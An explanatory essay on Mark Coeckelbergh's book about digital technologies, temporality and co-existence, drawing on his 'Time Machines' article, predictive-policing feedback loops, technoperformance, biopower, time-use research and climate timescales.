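# Mark Coeckelbergh's Digital Technologies, Temporality, and the Politics of Co-Existence (2023)

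## The book and the earlier argument that AI is a time machine

Mark Coeckelbergh's *Digital Technologies, Temporality, and the Politics of Co-Existence* (2022) is a 92-page book about how digital technologies shape people's relation to time, and what this means for how they live together. Coeckelbergh is a Belgian philosopher who teaches the philosophy of media and technology at the University of Vienna. According to the publisher's description, life online is hurried, people on social media are tied to the present yet hardly present to themselves or each other, and climate change makes them afraid of the future. Coeckelbergh asks how anyone can live a good life under those conditions, and how people should co-exist.

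Palgrave Macmillan published the e-book in 2022 and the hardback in January 2023, when Coeckelbergh announced the book on his website (*New book*, 2023). A Japanese translation followed in 2024. Jakub Peloušek (2024) summarizes the book's three chapters in his review for the Czech journal *Pro-Fil*. The introduction covers the feeling that time is scarce and speeding up. The middle chapter combines process philosophy and narrative theory with Coeckelbergh's concept of technoperformance, which treats the use of technology as a performance that devices help to direct. In the last chapter, Coeckelbergh looks for a common time that people can share and act in together. Peloušek calls the book "highly accessible" and a good introduction to Coeckelbergh's philosophy. He raises no objections and spends most of his three pages on summary, so the review is more useful for learning what the book covers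 than for judging whether its argument works.

Coeckelbergh had already tried out two of the book's three concepts, process and narrative, in a 2021 article on AI. Both come from earlier philosophers, and the article is hard to follow without some knowledge of their work.

### Bergson and Ricoeur on time

Process philosophy is the view that the world consists of becoming rather than of fixed things. Its best-known exponents are Alfred North Whitehead and Henri Bergson. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henri Bergson (1859-1941)*, Bergson came to this view when he noticed that scientific definitions of time have no bearing on the passage of time as people live it. A clock divides an hour into sixty equal, interchangeable minutes, laid side by side like marks on a ruler. But for somebody waiting an hour for an exam result, the first thirty-nine minutes change how the fortieth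 feels. Bergson called this continuous, lived time duration, and the ruler version "spatialised" time. In his view, duration is more than a feeling and runs through all of reality at different rhythms, from near-inert matter to living things and artistic invention.

At a meeting in Paris on 6 April 1922, Bergson asked Albert Einstein how the time of relativity relates to the time people experience. Einstein answered that "the time of the philosophers does not exist", and the exchange hurt Bergson's standing among scientists. Coeckelbergh sides with Bergson. He holds that instruments produce what people call objective time, and that physicists go wrong when they make a metaphysics out of it. That is a large claim, but much of his later argument doesn't depend on it. Working hours, deadlines and update cycles are human arrangements whatever the truth about relativity, and people can ask whether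 they have arranged them well.

Paul Ricoeur (1913–2005) approached time through storytelling. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Ricoeur (1913—2005)* illustrates his starting point with the sentence "Today is my birthday". The sentence places a day in the succession of dates, which Ricoeur calls cosmological time, and marks it as meaningful for somebody with a past and a future, which he calls phenomenological time. Narrative joins the two into human time. The main step is emplotment, which means arranging characters, motives and events into a plot that forms a meaningful whole. Ricoeur developed the term from Aristotle's *Poetics*. For example, a dismissal, a divorce and a move abroad can be listed as three dated events. Once someone says that she lost her job, that the strain ended her marriage and that she left to start again, each event helps to explain the next. Emplotment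 draws on what people already understand about action (who did it, why, against whom), and the story then changes how they understand their own lives.

Bergson and Ricoeur agree less than Coeckelbergh's use of them suggests. Bergson treats measured time as derived from duration. Ricoeur holds that lived time and plain succession presuppose each other, and he still assumes an objective order of time, even if nobody can know it directly. Coeckelbergh needs only the weaker claim that instruments and stories both help shape the time people live by.

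### Three relations between AI and time

In *Time Machines*, Coeckelbergh (2021) complains that philosophers of technology usually treat AI as an object, such as a program, a robot or a self-driving car. He wants to treat it as a process and as part of a narrative, and he sets out three relations between AI and time.

For Coeckelbergh, "the time of AI" consists of the stories people tell about AI. Some are vast, like the Singularity, in which machines overtake human intelligence and spread into the cosmos. Others are personal, like that of a woman who takes a system's failure to recognise her as evidence of how racist her society is. These stories affect how people act and think. Believers in the Singularity, for example, may steer research towards it, and they see each new system as a step on the way. Coeckelbergh observes that their story takes its "grammar" from Moore's Law, the doubling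 of the transistors on a chip every two years, and so extends a trend in hardware to the history of the universe.

"AI in time" refers to the work of building and using a system. Data scientists collect data, analyse them and fit a model. A project plan shows these steps as a row of boxes, which is spatialised time in Bergson's sense, but people live through each step, interpreting and choosing as they go. Following this process can help a critic go beyond calling a system biased and work out what to repair, by asking whether the bias came from internet text or from a decision by the development team.

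Most of the argument rests on the remaining relation, "AI-time", in which AI helps shape the time people live in. Coeckelbergh calls AI a time machine because it links past, present and future by classifying people using old data, predicting what will happen, and making decisions or manipulating people.

Coeckelbergh's example of classification is hiring. A company trains an algorithm on records of past job interviews, and the algorithm then sorts new applicants according to the interviewers' judgments, including their prejudices. It therefore shapes the company's future and the lives of the people it rejects. The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) describes the same loop in hiring tools, including Amazon's, with biased selections becoming training data for the next round. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) add in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive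 Policing* that a hiring algorithm gets feedback only on the people the company hired. This makes the loop worse, because the data contain no evidence of mistaken rejections.

To illustrate how AI makes decisions, Coeckelbergh imagines an automated judge that rules on parole. The ruling changes the prisoner's life, enters the history of the court and feeds into later uses of AI. The feedback has a gap here too, since only released prisoners can show whether they would reoffend. For manipulation he gives a milder example, an online shop such as Amazon that uses a statistical profile to nudge customers towards products. He calls AI a character in the story when it decides and a "co-narrator" when it manipulates. He adds that AI has no intentions and does not make sense of anything, so it does not narrate as a person does.

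Even with that proviso, the metaphor suits some of the cases better than others. A label such as "high risk" on a prisoner's file functions partly as a plot, because it describes to the court what sort of character he is and predicts what he will do next. A suggestion to buy a second pair of shoes is an event that the customer may or may not fit into a story of her own, so the plain statement that AI influences her would leave out very little.

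### Predictions that defeat themselves and predictions that come true

Coeckelbergh's example of prediction is predictive policing, which uses past crime data to decide where to send patrols. He writes that if AI predicts more crime in an area, the police may concentrate on it and prevent crimes there, making the prediction a "self-defeating prophecy".

Suppose a model forecasts 20 burglaries next month in one district, North, and 10 in neighbouring South. The police move patrols to North, and householders there report only 12 burglaries. The forecast was wrong, though there might have been 20 burglaries if it had not been made. This happens because the patrols deter burglars and because the count comes from householders, who notice a break-in whether or not a police car was near.

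Without the second condition, the outcome reverses. In another invented case, North and South each have 100 drug offences a month, and nobody reports them, so the police file contains only what officers see. Police have patrolled North more in the past, and the file holds 60 offences from North and 40 from South. The police have ten patrols, each of which spots 2 per cent of the offences in its district, and they divide them in line with the file, six to North and four to South. By the end of the month, the northern patrols have recorded 12 offences and the southern ones 8. The file now stands at 72 to 48, the same ratio as before, so the forecast looks sound. If the police instead send all ten patrols to North because it has more recorded offences, the file moves to 80 against 40 after one month and 100 against 40 after two, although the amount of crime in each district hasn't changed.

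Coeckelbergh leaves out the possibility that both effects occur together. Suppose the six northern patrols deter 10 of the 100 offences. They still record about 11 of the remaining 90, while the four southern patrols record 8 out of 100. North now has less crime than South but more recorded crime. The prediction has made itself false, but the model learns only from the records, which seem to confirm it.

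Ensign and colleagues proved that the self-confirming loop follows from the way such systems learn. They picture an urn with balls of two colours, one for each district. Every day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the district of that colour; if the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in. When the two crime rates are equal, the long-run mix depends on the starting mix and on luck, so the system never learns that the districts are alike. When the rates differ, the chance that the next added ball belongs to district A is

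$$\frac{n_A\lambda_A}{n_A\lambda_A+n_B\lambda_B}$$

where *n* is the number of balls of each colour and *λ* the crime rate. Each discovery raises *n* and with it the chance of another visit. If district A has a crime rate of 10 per cent and district B one of 11 per cent, the officer's visits go over entirely to B in the long run, although B's fair share would be about 52 per cent.

Reports from residents weaken the loop, because people can telephone the police from a district that no officer visits. For the same two rates, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives A about 46 per cent of the patrols when reports and officers' discoveries count equally, close to the 48 per cent it should have. When discoveries carry nine-tenths of the weight, A's share falls to 38 per cent. However, the model holds crime rates fixed, so it excludes the deterrence on which Coeckelbergh's example depends.

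PredPol, the best-known commercial predictive policing system, took its mathematics from models of earthquake aftershocks. In its model, one crime raises the expected crime rate in the same area, and the effect fades with time. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats a good explanation of why this method goes wrong when applied to crime. Seismographs are everywhere and register an earthquake wherever it happens, while police officers mostly record crimes that happen near them.

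It is less clear than in the urn example how far this happens in a real city and whom it harms. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore. Over that period, predictive systems were fairer and more accurate than ordinary hot-spot policing, in which police go where the records show most crime, but their bias grew faster. In some cases the bias sent too many patrols to White neighbourhoods, the opposite of what earlier work on Oakland had found. These are simulations, and a longer run might reverse the ranking. The results still count against the idea that only AI fixes people in the past, since a plain map of old crimes had similar problems. They also support Coeckelbergh's remark that a system's effects depend on the history of the place where people use it. His point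 is political too, since residents may feel targeted and connect the patrols with older discrimination even where the patrols reduce crime.

Computer scientists study such predictions under the name performative prediction, which covers forecasts that change what they forecast, whether the change makes them false or makes them come true (*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, 2026). The economist Oskar Morgenstern had already argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because a public prediction can negate itself. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows, however, that it is always possible to efficiently find predictions that shape outcomes and still pass strict tests of calibration, which check that events given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. Such predictions are not always desirable. This finding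 is useful for Coeckelbergh's argument because a police force's forecast could pass every statistical test just because its own patrols make it come true, so the forecast's accuracy is not enough to decide whether the force should act on it.

### What Coeckelbergh proposes

A system that learns from old data tends to treat people according to what they cannot change, such as their ethnic origin or past behaviour. Coeckelbergh's answer is to "make time in a different way". People may resist such systems, or demand ones that repair bias instead of repeating it. He wants people to have time to interpret and judge what a system produces. He also wants the stories of the people a system affects to be part of its development. He notes that these people now mostly speak up afterwards, in the media or through a legal right of reply, when it is usually too late.

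Coeckelbergh does not say whose stories should count, who should collect them, or what a developer should do when a story and a dataset disagree. The policing research suggests that stories could help show where data are missing. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues, in which crime models predicted fewer hotspots in districts where victims seldom go to the police, whatever the real crime rate. Victim surveys can reveal these unreported offences, and so can residents who explain why they do not call the police, provided someone asks them before the model goes into use. Ensign and colleagues instead propose changing the data that enter the system to prevent a runaway feedback loop. That can correct the numbers, but it gives residents no say in whether they want the patrols. Coeckelbergh calls his project both technical and normative, and it does seem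 to need both parts.

### Two difficulties

One part of the article is now out of date. Coeckelbergh compares AI with writing, which also fixes the past and escapes its author's control, but says AI differs because it produces numbers, such as probabilities and correlations, rather than language. He says people who know data science must then translate these numbers into something that matters in human lives. This was a fair description of a risk score in 2021, but it doesn't fit language models, which still calculate probabilities but present the reader with prose.

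The problem goes beyond an outdated example, because Coeckelbergh located human interpretation in the translation. A parole officer who receives the figure 0.7 has to decide what it means, but one who receives a fluent paragraph on the prisoner's character and prospects gets an interpretation with much of the emplotment already done. The term "co-narrator" was a stretch for the shopping site but fits this case almost literally. Coeckelbergh's contrast between a text that invites dialogue and an AI that denies it also needs revision, since a chatbot at least replies. His point about the past still holds, because the model calculates its prose from what people have already written and not from any experience of its own. Coeckelbergh (2022) anticipated part of this in *Response*, an exchange about language and robots, where he wrote that AI systems which create or co-author texts raise the question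 of humans' "hermeneutic responsibility", their responsibility for interpretation. He later wrote a book about language models with David Gunkel and, in 2025, a paper on such models and truth.

Responsibility is the harder problem, because Coeckelbergh takes process philosophy far enough to deny that humans and AI are fixed and separate. He holds that both emerge from the process. A shopper who thinks of herself as autonomous becomes a manipulated consumer, and the work of data science forms the data scientist. If so, it is hard to say who should answer for a bad outcome, because everyone who might is also a product of the process that led to it. Coeckelbergh replies that this is not determinism. Humans are co-makers of the processes and co-narrators of the stories, and they have the freedom to change them, which brings responsibility.

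The reply shows that somebody is responsible, but not who. "We" co-make a policing system, but the company that sold it, the analyst who chose the records and the commander who sent the patrols did different things, and the residents did hardly any of them. Coeckelbergh could have drawn on Ricoeur here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Ricoeur* says that he always saw people as agents responsible for their actions, while denying that anyone is fully master of himself. Coeckelbergh could similarly say that roles emerge from the process, and that the people who take them up can still answer for what they do in them. His own account of AI in time would then help identify who is responsible for what, since it divides the work into steps, and somebody made a choice at each step. In the urn model, for instance, someone has to decide how much weight to give officers' discoveries relative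 to residents' calls, and depending on that decision, the quieter district gets anything from nearly half of the patrols to none.

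## How digital technologies order time

*Time Machines* dealt mostly with AI systems that judge people or predict what they will do. According to Peloušek, the second chapter of the 2023 book applies the ideas of process and narrative to digital technologies in general and adds the concept of performance. Coeckelbergh calls the result "technoperformances of time" in the chapter's title.

Coeckelbergh's earlier publications explain the narrative and performance parts in more detail. Process is the starting point because it leads us to ask how years of use have changed both a user and a phone, instead of treating them as two finished things that happen to meet.

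### Technologies that arrange events

In *Narrative Technologies*, Coeckelbergh and Reijers (2016) claim that technologies themselves help organise events into a plot, as well as featuring in the stories people tell. In Ricoeur's theory, a plot has both a sequence and a whole that gives each event its meaning. Driving a car, one of their examples, has both. The driver gets in, adjusts the seat and mirrors, starts the engine, checks the fuel and drives off. Some of these events have a fixed order, since the engine has to start before the car can leave. The driver can adjust the mirrors earlier or later, but doing so makes sense only as part of driving as a whole, which includes responding to other people on the road.

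Coeckelbergh and Reijers then place technologies on two scales, one of which runs from passive to active. An active technology, such as a bookkeeping system, resembles a written text and organises characters and events whenever somebody uses it. A passive one, such as fire, belongs to the background that people already understand, and humans write most of the stories it appears in.

The other scale runs from engaging to abstracting. An engaging technology stays close to actual people dealing with each other, in what Ricoeur calls public time. An abstracting one replaces them with "quasi-characters" such as markets, companies or nations. The term comes from Ricoeur's account of history. "Germany attacked France in May 1940" makes a country the main character, but a historian who wants to explain the attack has to go back to the people who gave the orders. Coeckelbergh and Reijers give an example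 of each combination:

| | Engaging | Abstracting |
|---|---|---|
| **Passive** | An old wooden bridge, which merchants and soldiers cross | A hydroelectric plant, part of a system of energy markets and grids |
| **Active** | A video game, whose plot changes with what the player does | Electronic trading, in which algorithms trade faster than people can |

Clocks also abstract time, because they separate the time of day from the sun and shadows people once used to tell it. In electronic trading, almost all that matters is the exact sequence of operations. The screen shows prices and funds, but not the person who can no longer sell her goods because the price has gone up.

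A weakness of the passive-active scale is that it mixes how text-like a technology is with how used to it people have become. Coeckelbergh and Reijers say that the bridge actively organised trade and war when it was new, and became passive after it had outlived its builders. But the bridge was never much like a text, even when it was new. Somebody who has had a news feed for fifteen years takes it for granted, like the bridge, yet it arranges new events for her every morning. For the book's purposes, it makes more sense to call the feed active, since it still affects how she spends her time.

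Technologies differ only by degree on these scales, and Coeckelbergh and Reijers say that placing a technology on them takes empirical study. They also reject determinism. A technology may be necessary for what people do with it, but it is never sufficient, and things could have turned out differently.

### Choreographers, directors and conductors

A plot gives the order and meaning of events but conveys little about their pace or what people's bodies are doing. In *Technoperformances* (2019), Coeckelbergh turned to the performing arts to describe these. He was responding to philosophers such as Don Ihde and Peter-Paul Verbeek, who study how artefacts "mediate" between people and the world. He objects that the user in their work is mostly an individual perceiver who hardly moves or meets anyone and has little history.

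Coeckelbergh uses dance to describe how people move with technology. Someone who checks a phone for messages makes gestures that a designer has laid out, and with practice stops noticing them. He uses theatre to describe how people act in front of others. He applies to social media the sociologist Erving Goffman's view of social life as a performance in which people try to control the impression they make. Social media users perform for an audience they usually cannot see. From music he takes rhythm and speed. Technology can therefore act as a choreographer, a director or a conductor. His examples of conductors include the industrial machine that controls workers' time, the digital calendar, and social media that create a rhythm of checking the phone. *Moved by Machines* (Coeckelbergh, 2020) developed the approach at book length and added stage magic, which raises questions about deception.

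Coeckelbergh uses a speed bump to explain why he chose the word "director". Bruno Latour and Verbeek treat the bump as a kind of actor because it slows cars down. Coeckelbergh objects that this puts the bump and the driver on the same level, as if they could negotiate, and leaves out the people who decided on the speed limit. He would say that the bump and those people direct the driver together. He also thinks that users keep some control and can improvise, so he prefers "co-director" and "co-conductor".

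These words mostly describe what happens to the user, rather than the machine. A human conductor hears the orchestra and feels the tempo she sets, but Coeckelbergh doubts that a machine could ever count as a performer, because it has no lived body and no experience of time.

### A runner and her watch

In a 2019 paper, Coeckelbergh mentions a running app that advises people when, how far and how fast to run. A hypothetical runner with a watch can illustrate how process, narrative and performance are connected.

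A woman who runs when the weather is good buys a running watch and signs up for a ten-kilometre race in October. Over the summer her resting pulse falls, Tuesday becomes her training day and she starts to think of herself as a runner. The watch changes too, as its software updates its estimate of her fitness after every run. The process consists of these changes in both her and the watch. The training plan is the narrative that connects her runs to the race. In it, a slow run on Thursday becomes "recovery" and a week of flu becomes a setback. The plan is engaging as long as it concerns her and the friends she runs with, but when the watch compares her with the average woman of her age, it introduces a quasi-character.

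The performance takes place on the road, where a runner slows to 5 minutes 50 seconds per kilometre. Her training plan sets a pace of 5:30, so her watch vibrates, and she speeds up before she has thought about it. She also runs up the last hill, which she would normally walk, because her friends will see her route and times online.

Performance explains something that narrative doesn't. The training plan explains why 5:30 matters to her, but a narrative needs somebody who follows it, and after a few weeks she responds to the vibration without interpreting it. Performance also accounts for pace. Suppose two messaging services carry the same messages between the same people in the same order, but one delivers them immediately and the other every evening at six. A summary of who wrote what to whom would be the same for both, yet only people who use the instant service have a reason to check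 their phones all day.

The conductor metaphor is most useful for asking who sets the rhythm for whom. The idea of process gives little help with that question, although Bergson's philosophy already has room for different rhythms. Other parts of the performance vocabulary add less, because Coeckelbergh and Reijers had already written that humans and computers "co-author" and "co-act" narratives, and their example of a driver adjusting the mirrors already showed a person moving with a machine.

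### Hurry, presence and the multitemporal world

Coeckelbergh criticizes hurry and also the kind of present to which digital technologies tie people. In Peloušek's summary, this present is "not present enough" and more or less an illusion of the true one.

An observation in the 2019 paper helps explain how somebody can be tied to the present and still miss it: people behave in certain ways during an event because they plan to post about it on Facebook. A father who films his daughter's school play has to follow it second by second, but he watches it as something other people will see later.

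The idea of a true present is harder to reconcile with the rest of Coeckelbergh's work. Drawing on the philosopher Judith Butler, he argued in 2019 that people form part of their identity by performing online, rather than expressing a ready-made offline identity there. If there is no true self behind the online performance, it is unclear why there should be a true present behind the online one. Coeckelbergh could drop the idea and still count it as a loss that the father's attention is divided between the play and a later audience, because that loss does not depend on whether a present free of technology ever existed.

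The book also describes a multitemporal world, in which the experience of time varies between people and activities, and digital technologies multiply these differences. Bräuchler and Mollerup trace this plurality back to the letterpress in *Theorising Media and Time*, and say that media affect both how fast content spreads and how people experience time.

If the world is multitemporal, with people living in different times, the publisher's description of digital existence as "hurried and fast" is too simple. The media scholar Sarah Sharma calls the claim that we live in a culture of speed one of the most ideological statements made about time today, and writes instead of many "interdependent temporalities". Somebody who orders dinner on her phone gains a free hour because a courier spends the evening racing a countdown. The idea of a multitemporal world can accommodate this dependence, which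 a general complaint about speed misses.

### Power over time

The courier's countdown is also a form of power. Peloušek says that Coeckelbergh updates Michel Foucault's concept of biopower by treating digital technologies as a means of exercising power over people. Foucault (1926–1984) contrasted the king's power to put his subjects to death with biopower, which manages life by training individual bodies and by regulating such things as birth rates and public health across whole populations. Timing was an important part of the training. In *Discipline and Punish*, Foucault cites a French military ordinance of 1766 that set the length and duration of each kind of marching step, which gave the army control over soldiers' movements as well as their working hours.

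The running watch illustrates both sides of biopower, since it regulates one woman's stride and compares her with a population. However, she bought the watch and can take it off, while the courier may lose work if he ignores the countdown. Control over time is most clearly control over people when somebody else sets the pace and they suffer for falling behind. Foucault would add that people also discipline themselves according to norms, as when a runner feels guilty on her rest day. Still, a critic needs to distinguish her situation from the courier's, and the term "biopower" doesn't help much because it fits both. It is more useful to ask, as Coeckelbergh did in 2019, who should decide how people organise their day and how much room the designers leave for improvisation.

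### Is life speeding up?

Coeckelbergh also asked in 2019 whether life is speeding up, and left the question open. Some of the best evidence comes from diaries of people's daily activities. The social scientist Jonathan Gershuny began looking for such diaries in the 1970s because he found hardly any data on how people spend their time. Scientific American's *Where Does Your Time Go?* reports that about a thousand diaries from the 1930s turned up in a tea chest at his university.

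The diaries give little support for a general speed-up. Gershuny and Oriel Sullivan found that men and women were sleeping more than before, on average eight and a half hours by 2015. Sexton's *The idea that people are busier than ever is surprisingly untrue* reports their conclusion that the acceleration of life may be more of a "folk narrative" than a real daily experience. *Work Effort in the UK* (2022), however, uses British diaries from four decades and finds that work effort has increased. Both findings can be right, since people may sleep longer and still work harder during working hours. *Pressed for Time*, Times Higher Education's review of the sociologist Judy Wajcman's book of the same name, reports her argument that people are not all equally short of time, and that devices evolve together with the lives of their users.

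Diaries are worse at detecting interruptions because they often divide the day into slots of ten or fifteen minutes, which are too long to capture a half-minute look at a phone. If two people each read for three hours and one checks her phone every six minutes, both may write "reading, three hours", even though one interrupted herself about thirty times and may feel that she never had a free evening. The diaries are therefore evidence against the claim that everyone is busier, but they don't show whether people's time is more interrupted.

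The book's diagnosis is easier to defend as a claim about how life feels, since people can feel short of time even if they sleep longer than their parents did. The publisher's unqualified claim that digital existence is fast needs evidence beyond people's feelings.

### Kitchin on the same change

Rob Kitchin, a social scientist at Maynooth University in Ireland, published a much broader study, *Digital Timescapes* (2023), within weeks of the hardback edition of Coeckelbergh's book. He argues that people now produce and experience time in a qualitatively different way than they did in the pre-digital era. He follows the change through six fields: memory and history, politics, governance, mobility and logistics, urban planning, and work.

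Kitchin shares some of Coeckelbergh's worries, and writes with Fraser in *Slow Computing* that digital technologies are "accelerating and fragmenting our lives". But Kitchin also covers deceleration and shrinking cities, and he discusses the shortage of time alongside unequal power over it. The fields he studies make it easier to see who holds that power, because they include employers who monitor working time and authorities who manage traffic. Coeckelbergh starts from a person using a device, so the employer's role becomes clear only when somebody asks who set the pace.

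One advantage of Coeckelbergh's approach is that it can explain how a schedule becomes a bodily habit. In an earlier paper on cities that run on real-time data, Kitchin himself called for philosophical as well as empirical work on the subject.

Coeckelbergh's concepts, however, do not support Kitchin's claim of a new era. They apply to hammers, clocks and conveyor belts as well as to phones, and the narrative scales allow only differences of degree. Of the features he describes, the most likely to be new is that smart technologies direct people during use. The running watch responds to the runner's last hundred metres, whereas a factory clock shows everyone the same time. A foreman with a stopwatch could also pace individual workers, but only a few at once and at the cost of his wages. Digital devices make individual pacing cheap enough for millions of people, which matters politically even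 if it is not a new kind of time.

Kitchin's remedies include slow computing, urban time policies and an ethics of "deceleration, disconnection and asynchronicity". Asynchronicity means that people need not all act or answer at the same moment. This freedom from other people's pace may matter more to the courier than any time he could share with them, but Coeckelbergh goes on to look for a common time.

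## Good times and common time under climate change

Coeckelbergh's last chapter moves from ethics to politics. He starts with what makes a time good and, according to Peloušek, departs from an individualistic version of virtue ethics. Virtue ethics, which goes back to Aristotle, asks what sort of person one should become. The individualistic version would treat a good time as a matter of character, as many people would, and advise somebody who can't put her phone away to practise patience and self-control.

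The idea of technoperformance gives him a good reason to do so, since people seldom set their own rhythm alone. Suppose ten colleagues answer work messages until ten at night, and all of them would rather stop at seven. Anyone who stops alone gets a quiet evening but comes to be seen as less committed than the other nine. The ten have to stop together, or their manager has to tell them to, because more self-control by one person doesn't solve this problem.

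### Focal occasions and kairos

Coeckelbergh draws on the American philosopher Albert Borgmann (1937–2023). One of Borgmann's best-known examples is the wood stove, which once gave a household a centre. Somebody cut the wood, somebody lit the fire, and the family gathered in the one warm room. Central heating supplies the warmth and makes the work and the gathering unnecessary. Borgmann called things like the stove "focal", from the Latin word for hearth. He hoped people would make room for practices that still bring them together around something that matters, such as a carefully prepared meal. A focal occasion is a time when people come together in this way.

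Coeckelbergh relates these occasions to kairos, the ancient Greek word for the right or favourable moment. *Nature–culture relationship process* contrasts kairos with chronos, or measured time, and describes the time of well-regulated action as a mixture of the two. A family dinner combines them. The family can create an opportunity for conversation by agreeing to eat at seven on Sunday, but nobody can schedule the moment when the grandmother starts to talk about the country she left and the others realise that now is the time to ask.

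This may be why Coeckelbergh wants an ethics that Peloušek calls "disciplined" and "non-romantic". A family that eats together only when everyone feels like it will soon eat together rarely, because there is always an easier way to spend the evening. The ethics is non-romantic in that Coeckelbergh calls for new technoperformances rather than a return to the stove, whereas readers have often found Borgmann nostalgic. Borgmann also counted running among his focal practices, and a designer can choose how the watch worn by the runner in the previous section affects it. If the watch reminds four friends of their Tuesday run and then stays silent, it helps to create a focal occasion, but if it vibrates whenever her pace drops, it distracts her from her friends.

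However, attention, company and good timing are not enough to make a time good. A crowd that gathers to drive a family out of its village may have all three. Peloušek mentions a further condition when he writes that finding a good time contributes to good co-existence. If so, whether a time is good also depends on how it affects people who are not there.

### Free time and common time

Coeckelbergh holds that making time is inherently political. Someone decides when the working week begins and ends, and the decision determines who can meet whom. People who must live together therefore need a common time in which they can act together.

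A Soviet experiment shows how common time differs from free time. In 1929, the government began to replace the seven-day week with a five-day cycle in which factories never closed. It divided workers into five groups, each with its own rest day. This gave workers more free time, with one day off in five instead of one in seven, but made it harder to share. If their groups were assigned at random, a husband and wife had a one-in-five chance of resting on the same day, and four friends had a one-in-125 chance. Families complained, machines wore out, and in 1931 the government brought back a common rest day.

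The case also shows a limit of the asynchronicity that Kitchin recommends. A courier benefits from not having to race a countdown, but an evening off does him little good if everyone he knows is working. He needs some time in common with other people as well as some freedom from their pace.

### The Anthropochrone

Coeckelbergh searches for common time in what he calls the Anthropochrone. Peloušek uses the word without defining it, but its parts suggest a meaning. The Anthropocene is the epoch in which humans alter the Earth as a whole, and its ending, "-cene", comes from the Greek for "new". Coeckelbergh replaces that ending with one from *chronos*, "time", which suggests that the Anthropochrone is the same epoch considered as an order of time. Peloušek adds that Coeckelbergh questions "anthropochronic thinking" and urges consideration of non-humans, so the term also seems to cover the habit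 of treating human schedules as the measure of all time.

One advantage of the new word is that it doesn't depend on geology's rules. Geologists voted in 2024 against making the Anthropocene a formal epoch, but their decision doesn't change people's trouble with time. The idea behind the word is less new. Renn, in *From the History of Science to Geoanthropology*, calls time "the single most crucial parameter" for understanding the Anthropocene, referring above all to the friction between different timescales. *Between the mud and the sky* likewise describes how human activities are entangled with other timescales, such as those of evolution. Coeckelbergh adds the question of how people should live together in such an age.

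Peloušek doesn't explain "contemporalization", another word from the chapter's title. Its form suggests that people become contemporaries by doing something, not just by being alive at the same time. The philosopher Peter Osborne describes contemporaneity as a coming together of different but equally present times. Contemporalization would then mean bringing such times into one present without ranking them.

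The anthropologist Johannes Fabian described the opposite of contemporalization in 1983, when he criticised colleagues for writing about living peoples as if they belonged to an earlier stage of history. An official who calls a village "fifty years behind" makes the same mistake. The villagers live in the same year as the official and have as much right to say what should happen next. If this reading is correct, contemporalization is the more useful of Coeckelbergh's two new words, because it names something people can do or fail to do.

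### Keeping time with the Earth

Climate change makes a shared present harder to achieve, because its causes and effects can be generations apart. Bastian's *Fatally Confused* (2012) starts from the environmentalist Bill McKibben's remark that people imagine nature as a stable background to their own hurried lives. They associate the Earth with long epochs such as the Jurassic, so they expect it to change slowly. But glaciers are melting at unprecedented rates, and human society is changing more slowly than they are.

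Coeckelbergh draws on geology to encourage what Peloušek calls a holistic understanding of time. But geology alone could deepen the confusion McKibben describes. Someone who learns to think in millions of years may conclude that the climate has always changed and that one century hardly matters. Geology helps only if she also learns how unusually fast the climate is changing now.

Bastian herself counts any change as a clock if people track it to coordinate with something they care about. Geologists use layers of rock, fishing communities use the tides, and the parents of a newborn use the child. Each clock works only for some purposes. Rock layers don't help a receptionist arrange a parcel collection, for example. When a community chooses a clock, it also chooses whom or what to coordinate with.

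Even official time involves such a choice. Atomic clocks count changes in caesium atoms, but the Earth's rotation is irregular, so timekeepers add leap seconds to keep the two close. In 2022, governments chose to allow a larger gap between official time and the Earth's rotation by 2035, mainly because leap seconds cause trouble for computer networks and satellite navigation.

Bastian concludes that clock time is failing to coordinate people with ecological change. She writes that a clock can show her whether she is late for work, but not whether it is too late to prevent runaway climate change. This puts too much blame on the clock. She also writes that plans for low-carbon energy are running decades behind, which nobody could know without a calendar. The difference between being late for work and being late on climate lies in the consequences people attach to the date. An employee who is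 late may lose pay the same week, whereas a government that misses a climate target may lose nothing.

Bastian's point about choosing whom to keep time with is still useful for Coeckelbergh, who wants to consider non-humans but cannot ask them to negotiate. In a keynote listed in the conference programme of the International Society for the Study of Time (ISST, 2023), she discussed citizen scientists who measure changing ecological times from their doorsteps. Suppose volunteers report that birds in their town now nest two weeks earlier, and the council moves its hedge-cutting accordingly. The council has then adjusted a human schedule to the birds without claiming to know how they experience time.

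### An illustration: one deadline on three timescales

Climate policy usually sets a target date. Ritter (2022), reviewing Coeckelbergh's earlier book *Green Leviathan or the Poetics of Political Liberty*, notes that according to scientific models people must stop emitting carbon dioxide completely. Governments have mostly turned this into the goal of net zero, where a country removes as much carbon dioxide as it emits. In a hypothetical case, a country emits 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and at the start of 2027 its parliament passes a law to reach net zero by the end of 2050.

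For politicians, the 24 years are six four-year parliaments. Most of those who vote for the law will have left office by the time it falls due, and each of the first five parliaments can leave the difficult work to the next.

A farmer has 24 harvests. She decides in autumn what to sow and learns the following summer whether it paid. If she wants to use less fertiliser, she gets one trial a year, and she could lose the farm after two bad trials in a row.

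Oceans and plants absorb part of any carbon dioxide emission within decades, and much slower processes remove the rest. In standard carbon-cycle models, about two-fifths of what people emit today will still be in the air in a hundred years, and more than a fifth in a thousand. Warming therefore depends mainly on total emissions, and much less on the date when they stop. If the country cuts its emissions evenly to zero from 2027, it emits 1,200 million tonnes by the deadline. If it makes no cuts for five parliaments and then cuts evenly to zero during the sixth, it also meets the deadline but emits 2,200 million tonnes.

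A common date therefore does not by itself give people a common time. To act together, they have to translate the total into terms that fit the rhythms they live by. Parliament could divide the 1,200 million tonnes among the six terms, with 367 million for the first and 33 million for the last, so that voters can judge each government by its own figure. Britain has had a similar system since 2008, with legally binding carbon budgets for five-year periods. The farmer needs any support for new methods before she sows, and insurance for a year when they fail.

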